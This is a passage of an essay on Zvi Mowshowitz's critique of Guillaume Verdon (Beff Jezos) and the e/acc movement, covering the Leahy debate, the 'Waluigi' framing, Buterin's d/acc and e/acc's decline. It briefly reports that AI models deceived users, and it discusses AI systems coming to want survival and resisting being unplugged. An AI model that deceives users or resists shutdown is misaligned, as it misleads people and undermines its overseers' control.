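In a follow-up essay, Mowshowitz divided Verdon into three characters. One of them, "Actually Based Beff Jezos", was reasonable. He discussed trade-offs, asked Leahy excellent questions that often had no good answer, and had a picture of the world remarkably similar to Leahy's and Mowshowitz's. Mowshowitz still thought he was wrong about some central things, but would have been happy to work with him.

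"Bold Based Beff Jezos" was civil but slippery. He would make a modest claim, switch to a much stronger one, and switch back, sometimes insisting that e/acc had only ever asked for the modest version. "Caustic Based Beff Jezos" was the X persona, which Mowshowitz called a "lying, trolling" character. That persona was absent from the debate but reappeared soon afterwards. Leahy had said that society limits competition and that the state ultimately enforces those limits through its monopoly on violence. During the debate Verdon said only that this was an unwise thing to say, but on X he treated it as a call for violence. Mowshowitz thought that reading was nonsense, since Leahy had only described how laws work.

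In December, Mowshowitz was "rather confident" that Verdon would accept his description of Verdon's beliefs. He later wrote that "We cannot know" which of the three Verdons was real. He didn't present this as a correction, but it greatly weakened his earlier claim, because someone who can't tell which Verdon is real can't say with confidence that Verdon expects his own policies to kill everyone.

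Verdon told Manifold in 2026 that social media rewarded extremes, so he had made Beff Jezos an "instrumental character" and taken the position furthest from the prevailing one, whatever his own opinions were. The account's posts are therefore weak evidence of what he believes. Mowshowitz's mistake is also easier to forgive, because readers in 2023 could not have known which posts to discount.

### What Verdon said in 2026

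In the same interview, Hsu asked what Verdon would say to people who feel that nothing could make up for it "if humans go away". Without denying that humans might go away, Verdon explained the feeling as a bias that evolution gave us because it helped our genes survive. He said we should set that bias aside and adopt a "substrate-agnostic morality".

He then said that humans who stay as they are will gradually become less fit and "die out". Others might redesign their genes with help from AI, or merge with machines. There will also be purely artificial minds with no tie to humans. He expects all of this to happen, thinks nobody can stop it, and said he was "at peace" with it.

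This is the clearest evidence that Verdon accepts a future without humans as they are now, but it isn't what Mowshowitz accused him of. In Verdon's account, people disappear over a long time by changing, merging or failing to keep up, whereas Mowshowitz was writing about machines that kill everyone alive. Verdon said he wanted a "symbiotic outcome" and was trying to avoid a war between people and machines. He also hoped AI would help people live longer and become more intelligent, and said we needn't leave our brains behind.

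Other remarks by Verdon fit badly with the defence that he cares above all about consciousness. He said that from the standpoint of physics, suffering is "not even an objective thing", and that pleasure and pain are just noisy signals of how likely we are to survive. He prefers to measure progress by how much free energy a civilisation captures and how long it lasts, and he called intelligence "the ultimate good". A civilisation of machines that felt nothing could do very well by all these measures.

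Verdon's reassurance about AI also conflicts with his theory. He told Hsu that current systems have "little to no interest" in their own survival, because they start up, do a bit of work from their notes and shut down. If that changed, he said, they might want to survive, and people who threatened to unplug them could provoke a conflict. But he also said that every system tries to maximise its persistence, and that systems become more intelligent to do so. If that's true, AIs will come to want to survive as they improve, whether or not anyone threatens them.

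## What did the e/acc label do to the AI debate after the OpenAI crisis?

Mowshowitz's second criticism was of the movement Verdon had started. He thought its supporters were using the e/acc label so aggressively that it had become "completely impossible to have a conversation" about AI.

Mowshowitz began making this case in his newsletter a week earlier, at the end of November 2023, soon after the fight over OpenAI. He wrote that people in some corners of Twitter were treating EA as a "folk devil". Leading accelerationists, including Verdon, often compared worry about AI to terrorism and treated any regulation of AI as a step towards totalitarianism. He concluded that e/acc in practice was "centrally the Waluigi to EA's Luigi".

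### The Waluigi of effective altruism

Mowshowitz used the name "Waluigi" for a position that people reach by inverting an opponent's. In Nintendo's games, Waluigi is the ill-tempered rival of the hero Luigi and wears a similar outfit, with the L on the cap turned upside down. People who study chatbots had already borrowed the name for the idea that a model that has learnt to play one character can easily flip into its opposite. In the essay on Beff Jezos, Mowshowitz wrote that the more he thought about the comparison, the better it fitted.

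Describing e/acc as the reverse of EA fits some of its content and also its name, which even Solana, who was on Verdon's side, described as a joke mocking EA. Mother Jones calls e/acc a "repudiation" of EA: effective altruists want the rich to give their money away, while accelerationists want every dollar made in technology to go back into technology companies. The description also explains why so many accelerationists would not admit that AI had any downside. People who merely like technology can concede some risks, but taking the reverse of EA's position rules out conceding the risk that EA talks about most.

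The model explains the "Notes" of 2022 much less well, because they draw on dissipative adaptation, Nick Land and a Hayekian case for markets, none of which comes from inverting effective altruism. Mowshowitz allowed for this by saying he was describing how e/acc behaved, regardless of what its founders had first imagined.

Mowshowitz didn't say what would disprove his claim that e/acc inverts EA, but there is a fairly simple test. Many effective altruists want more nuclear power and faster vaccine development, and so do most people who love technology. If e/acc's supporters were only inverting EA, they would stop supporting both on learning that effective altruists liked them. Mowshowitz agreed with e/acc's supporters on most matters outside AI, which suggests that they didn't. So any inversion was confined to AI and to EA itself.

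He also said that America's two main parties are, to a considerable degree, Waluigis to each other. If that's right, long quarrels commonly produce this kind of inversion, and you can't tell from its presence in e/acc who started the quarrel or who is right.

### "Accelerate or decel"

Accelerationists liked to ask people whether they were for acceleration or were "decels". This conflated whether the world should build most things faster with whether it should build superhuman AI faster. Mowshowitz answered yes to the first question and no to the second, and he thought most of the people insulted as "decels" did too.

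Mowshowitz also thought the tactic was foolish. Its users assumed that nobody would choose to be a "decel", which may be true in parts of Silicon Valley, but plenty of people elsewhere would happily choose it. Accelerationists who insisted on the choice would lose the argument with the public. Their new opponents would dislike technology in general, unlike the technology-loving libertarians the accelerationists had been insulting.

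According to Mowshowitz, anyone who asks the question is almost certainly a full accelerationist, because anyone else would ask a better one. That goes too far, since reporters used the same division as a convenient description of the quarrel. Two days after Altman's firing, Lichtenberg (2023) set the scene with accelerationists and doomers in *Billionaire 'techno-optimist' Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman*. Robison (2023) also divided Silicon Valley into the two camps in *Legendary Silicon Valley investor Vinod Khosla says the existential risk of sentient AI is "not worthy of conversation"*. Yet the same article quotes LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, who doesn't fit either camp very well because he wanted people to pay attention to the risks but thought it mattered more "to not fumble the future".

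Mowshowitz compared e/acc to "Lawful Stupid", a gamers' joke about characters who follow a rule even when it is obviously leading to disaster. He said the same of "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which Marc Andreessen had published in October 2023, a month before the OpenAI crisis. Andreessen attacked the idea that society should regulate technology or weigh its risks against its benefits, and named Nick Land among his "patron saints". Andreessen also wrote that slowing AI down would lead to deaths, and that letting people die whom AI could have saved was a form of murder. People who see their opponents as murderers will find it hard to compromise with them. This way of talking about opponents predates the crisis, but the crisis gave many more people a reason to adopt it.

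### Vinod Khosla's attack

Mowshowitz's main example of the new rudeness was a post by Vinod Khosla, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems and an early investor in OpenAI. Mowshowitz said Khosla was missing the point "on every level" and didn't realize that the people he was attacking shared his enthusiasm for nuclear power and most other inventions.

Khosla made similar arguments elsewhere. In an opinion piece for The Information that November, he said OpenAI's board had misapplied its "religion" of effective altruism and put at risk free doctors for everyone and nearly free tutors for every child. On Newcomer's *Cerebral Valley* (2023), he dismissed existential risk as "nonsensical" talk from academics with nothing better to do. In December, Robison reported, he told a conference that a sentient AI was about as likely to kill everyone as an asteroid, and that China was far more dangerous.

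Khosla's comparison with asteroids is a strong claim, because astronomers have found nearly all the asteroids big enough to threaten civilisation and none of them is on course to hit the Earth this century. Nobody has done anything comparable for AI. He would need a good argument to be as confident about AI as about asteroids, but he said the subject barely deserved a conversation. His worry about China is more serious. It is a reason to seek an agreement or accept some danger, but it doesn't show that the danger is tiny.

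E/acc probably had little to do with Khosla's views. He had money in OpenAI and had just watched its board nearly break it. According to Newcomer, he also firmly opposed open-source AI models, which anyone can download and change. That position conflicts with Verdon's fear that a few companies will end up controlling AI. Mowshowitz had noticed people across the political spectrum attacking EA and accusing it of resembling their enemies. He attributed this to EA's refusal to take sides, which let each side assume it belonged to the other.

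### Many positions under one name

Mowshowitz ended the essay with a list, which he expanded on 7 December, of mutually exclusive positions that he thought e/acc had combined. He found some far more reasonable than others. Someone who doubts that anyone will ever build AGI can put "e/acc" in a profile, and so can someone who hopes AGI will replace humanity. Both would vote against a law to slow AI down, even though at least one of them must be badly wrong about AGI.

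Mowshowitz believed that most e/acc supporters held one of the more reasonable positions. An earlier Twitter poll by the researcher Daniel Eth was consistent with this, with about 11 per cent choosing the pro-extinction answer. Mowshowitz asked supporters to drop the label and say what they actually thought. He was less kind in his follow-up essay, *On the Debate Between Jezos and Leahy*, where he described Verdon's supporters as a "motley crew of malcontents" with many different reasons for joining.

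An accelerationist could fairly answer that every coalition has internal disagreements. The people who worry about AI range from those who want to ban it to those who build it at OpenAI, and they agree on almost nothing except that there is something to worry about. But the disagreement within e/acc is unusually large. Its supporters differ over whether human extinction would matter, while members of a political party may differ over the tax rate but seldom over something so basic.

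### Is e/acc only a meme?

Solana thought all this took e/acc much too seriously. He wrote that it was only a funny meme in favour of technology, not a movement, and not a cult, "as Effective Altruism, for example, increasingly appears to be". Mowshowitz called this "gaslighting". He replied that a meme does not come with loyalty badges in people's profiles, several manifestos, or demands that everyone declare a side.

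One LessWrong reader wasn't persuaded, because people who share a meme do all these things too. The reader suggested that an idea could turn people who absorb it into "rude unthinking fanatics" without producing a movement.

Solana's own article is better evidence against him. He described Verdon as the "unofficial leader" of a community, called its anonymous posters a "raucous pirate army", and told technologists to stop talking to people who want to destroy them. Most people would call a group with a leader, followers and enemies a movement. Verdon had also presented it as one. His first announcement, quoted in The New Atlantis, was partly a joke, but it said "We hope you join us in this new endeavour", and many people did.

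The argument over the word matters because the defence "it's only a meme" lets supporters campaign on a position and then say they were joking when somebody criticises it.

### Gina Raimondo and the warning of a backlash

Mowshowitz feared that e/acc's manner was "almost designed to generate a backlash", and he pointed to perhaps the first mention of the movement by someone in high office. He was probably referring to remarks by Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, at the Reagan National Defense Forum the weekend after Forbes named Verdon. She linked "effective acceleration" with Silicon Valley's old motto about moving fast and breaking things. "We can't embrace that with AI, it's too dangerous", she said, according to The National Interest's *Commerce Secretary Antagonizes Chip Manufacturers Amid Conflicting AI Messaging*.

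That article is hostile to Raimondo. Its author, the software engineer Dylan Dean, thought she was railing against the people who keep America ahead. He argued that if AI is so dangerous, staying ahead of China matters even more. Raimondo agreed with him about China. The Washington Times (2023) reports that at the same event she said America was a couple of years ahead and could not let China catch up, and she asked for more money to enforce the controls on chip exports. She wanted American AI to lead but thought e/acc was reckless, a position that doesn't fit a choice between acceleration and "decel".

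Her remark shows that the name had reached a cabinet member within two years of a half-joking tweet and had made a bad impression. It doesn't show that e/acc led to any regulation. President Biden had given her department new powers over AI in an executive order that October, before she spoke publicly about effective acceleration.

### A corrective, or two versions of the same mistake?

Nadia Asparouhova, who writes about the tech industry's culture, took a much kinder view. In her essay for The New Atlantis, she presents accelerationism as an "overdue corrective" to years of gloom in Silicon Valley. She acknowledges that not everyone welcomed it at first. Several people who read Verdon's announcement asked what e/acc was, and the political scientist Samo Burja complained that accelerationism was now "just a buzzword".

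Her account explains why cheerful, sensible people joined, which the Waluigi model doesn't. An engineer who was tired of hearing that technology ruins everything could find e/acc refreshing without having an opinion on effective altruism. Both explanations can be true, of different people or at different times. Many supporters may have joined out of optimism before the OpenAI crisis gave them an enemy. But a movement to correct pessimism could have been friendly to people like Mowshowitz, who are optimistic about technology other than AI, and e/acc mostly wasn't.

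Molly White, who writes Citation Needed, argued that EA and e/acc both offer a thin philosophical justification for what the technology industry already wanted to do. In her view, effective altruists may ask for a slower pace, but they still push to build AI. That November, the novelist and critic Cory Doctorow also criticized both camps for assuming that adding data and computing power to a program that predicts the next word would eventually produce a superior being. He compared this to breeding faster and faster horses in the hope of getting a locomotive.

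White is right that some people who feared AI also helped to found the companies that build it. But others, such as Yudkowsky, wanted everyone to stop building it, which the industry did not want to do. Doctorow's objection is weaker in 2026 than it was in 2023, because AI systems can now do far more, and much of the progress came from making the same basic kind of program larger and training it better. It is still unclear whether any of these systems is conscious. That matters to Verdon, who wants to spread consciousness, but Mowshowitz's fear concerns only what the machines can do.

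The philosopher Émile Torres also sees the two movements as related. In Truthdig's *'Effective Accelerationism' and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, Torres connects them with the "TESCREAL bundle", a name that Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru gave to a cluster of futuristic beliefs that are very influential in Silicon Valley. This fits the Waluigi model, because Waluigi closely resembles Luigi. Torres also says that the accelerationists won when Altman returned to OpenAI. His return pleased them, but OpenAI's staff and Microsoft brought it about.

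### Did Mowshowitz make things worse?

Mowshowitz complains about vitriol, but in the same essay he calls the other side's debate an "obnoxious cesspool" and its plan for the future "mind-blowingly stupid". The Waluigi model is also rather insulting, because telling people that their position is merely the reverse of somebody else's implies that they haven't thought about it.

One of Mowshowitz's readers blamed his misreading of Verdon on the tone of the debate, saying that personal attacks irritate people so much that nobody finds out what anyone else believes. The week before, the newsletter had carried a quotation from the AI pioneer Jürgen Schmidhuber, who had called humanity a "small stepping stone" towards greater complexity. The colleague who passed it on took it as approval of human extinction. Another reader objected that Schmidhuber hadn't said so, and wished people would be "a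 tad more hesitant to accuse others of wanting omnicide". Others thought the colleague's interpretation was fair, given what Schmidhuber had said elsewhere.

Commenting on *On the Debate Between Jezos and Leahy*, a reader worried that tribalism was setting in "on our end as well". The reader suggested that people who fear AI publicly correct any bad argument their own side makes against e/acc, as they would if an opponent had made it against them.

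These complaints are fair, but the two sides weren't equally at fault. Mowshowitz didn't call his opponents terrorists. He said repeatedly that most of e/acc's supporters were better than the label, condemned the doxxing of a man he thought dangerous, and kept asking for a debate. His worst lapse was the heading in which he said Verdon advocated what he expected to kill everyone. A reader who believed that would see no point in talking to Verdon.

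### Buterin's compromise

Mowshowitz saw one way out in "d/acc", which Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, had proposed in "My techno-optimism" days before Mowshowitz's essay. The "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential. Buterin agrees with the accelerationists that technology is usually beneficial and that delay usually does more harm than good. But he thinks people should choose which technologies to speed up, and favour those that make it easier to defend than to attack.

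Buterin's examples include pandemic prevention, supply chains that can survive a shock, tools that protect privacy, and ways of sorting truth from falsehood, such as the notes X users attach to misleading posts. When defence is easy, people don't have to spend their lives preparing for a fight, and nobody needs a powerful government to keep them safe. He also admits that decentralised systems are much better at rewarding people for helping others than at stopping people from harming them.

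Mowshowitz endorsed nearly all of this for everything except AGI, where Buterin described a choice between bad options. If one group builds AGI first, that group could become something close to a world government, even if the AGI does exactly what its makers want. If many groups build it at once, they will race, and Buterin doubted that the result would be stable. Voters in his polls preferred to delay AI by ten years, but Mowshowitz observed that they would face the same choice ten years later.

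Buterin proposes connecting people more closely with machines, for example through brain-computer interfaces, so that AI adds to human abilities instead of replacing them. Mowshowitz couldn't see why anybody would stick to that. If an AI takes a minute to make a decision and a person takes an hour to check it, a company that skips the check can make 61 decisions in the time its careful rival makes one. The careful company will lose unless the checks prevent very expensive mistakes or the law requires them. A faster connection to the brain would speed up the check, but the AI is getting faster too. Mowshowitz called Buterin's piece an excellent statement of the problem without a solution to it.

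People on both sides loved Buterin's piece anyway. The economist Tyler Cowen recommended it, and so did Andreessen, who also linked to a careful response by the scientist Michael Nielsen. This counts against Mowshowitz's claim that conversation had become impossible, since one was going on the week he first made it. But he suspected that accelerationists had accepted the piece because of Buterin's reputation and the letters "acc", which would mean they were still judging by the label.

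### What became of e/acc

The blogger Alexey Guzey predicted that e/acc would be gone by the end of 2024. Mowshowitz was a little more cautious and expected everyone to move on to a different label within a year.

Both were too early. Mowshowitz was still writing about "the e/acc boys" in *AI #114*, in spring 2025. He was amused that even they had begun to complain about misaligned AI, meaning AI that doesn't do what its makers intended. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 were deceiving users often enough to be less useful. A year and a half of argument had done little to bring the two sides together, but after a few months of using untrustworthy software they shared a complaint.

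By 2026 Guzey's prediction looked right except for its date. *The Slow Death of the Accelerationist* (2026), a LessWrong post, describes the movement as mostly dead and hardly mentioned on Twitter or popular technology podcasts. In *What is up with e/acc*, the AI researcher Katja Grace wondered whether there were many accelerationists, and could think of very few notable ones besides Verdon. Both accounts are personal impressions, not based on counts of posts or profiles. But Grace had also noticed that film-makers kept looking for somebody to speak for e/acc. *The AI Doc*, a documentary she had watched, gave Verdon perhaps more screen time than any other optimist. Film-makers were still presenting the debate as two camps after one had mostly disappeared, perhaps because they needed somebody to argue the other side.

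*The Slow Death of the Accelerationist* also attributes the movement's unity to a shared rebellion against the government and anyone who had doubted its members. Those members included founders of small software companies, famous investors, and far-right posters who enjoyed the attention and the money. If that's right, e/acc was bound to struggle once the government came round to its view. Donald Trump, whose campaign Andreessen had supported, revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025.

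The label doesn't deserve credit for this. Andreessen was rich and well connected long before he had heard of Beff Jezos, and the argument for speed that now has the most influence in Washington is Khosla's about China, not Verdon's about thermodynamics. In the Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy*, the two teams agreed that America had to develop AI quickly. They disagreed about whether rushing would make the country safer or lead to escalation, and whether the resulting technology would justify looser guardrails. Unlike with "accelerate or decel", people can answer those questions differently without being cast as enemies of progress.

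Mowshowitz's warning of a backlash is the hardest of the forecasts to test. People can turn against AI because they lost a job or saw a convincing fake video, without having heard of e/acc. To attribute a backlash to e/acc, you would have to show that people who knew about it became more hostile to AI than similar people who didn't.
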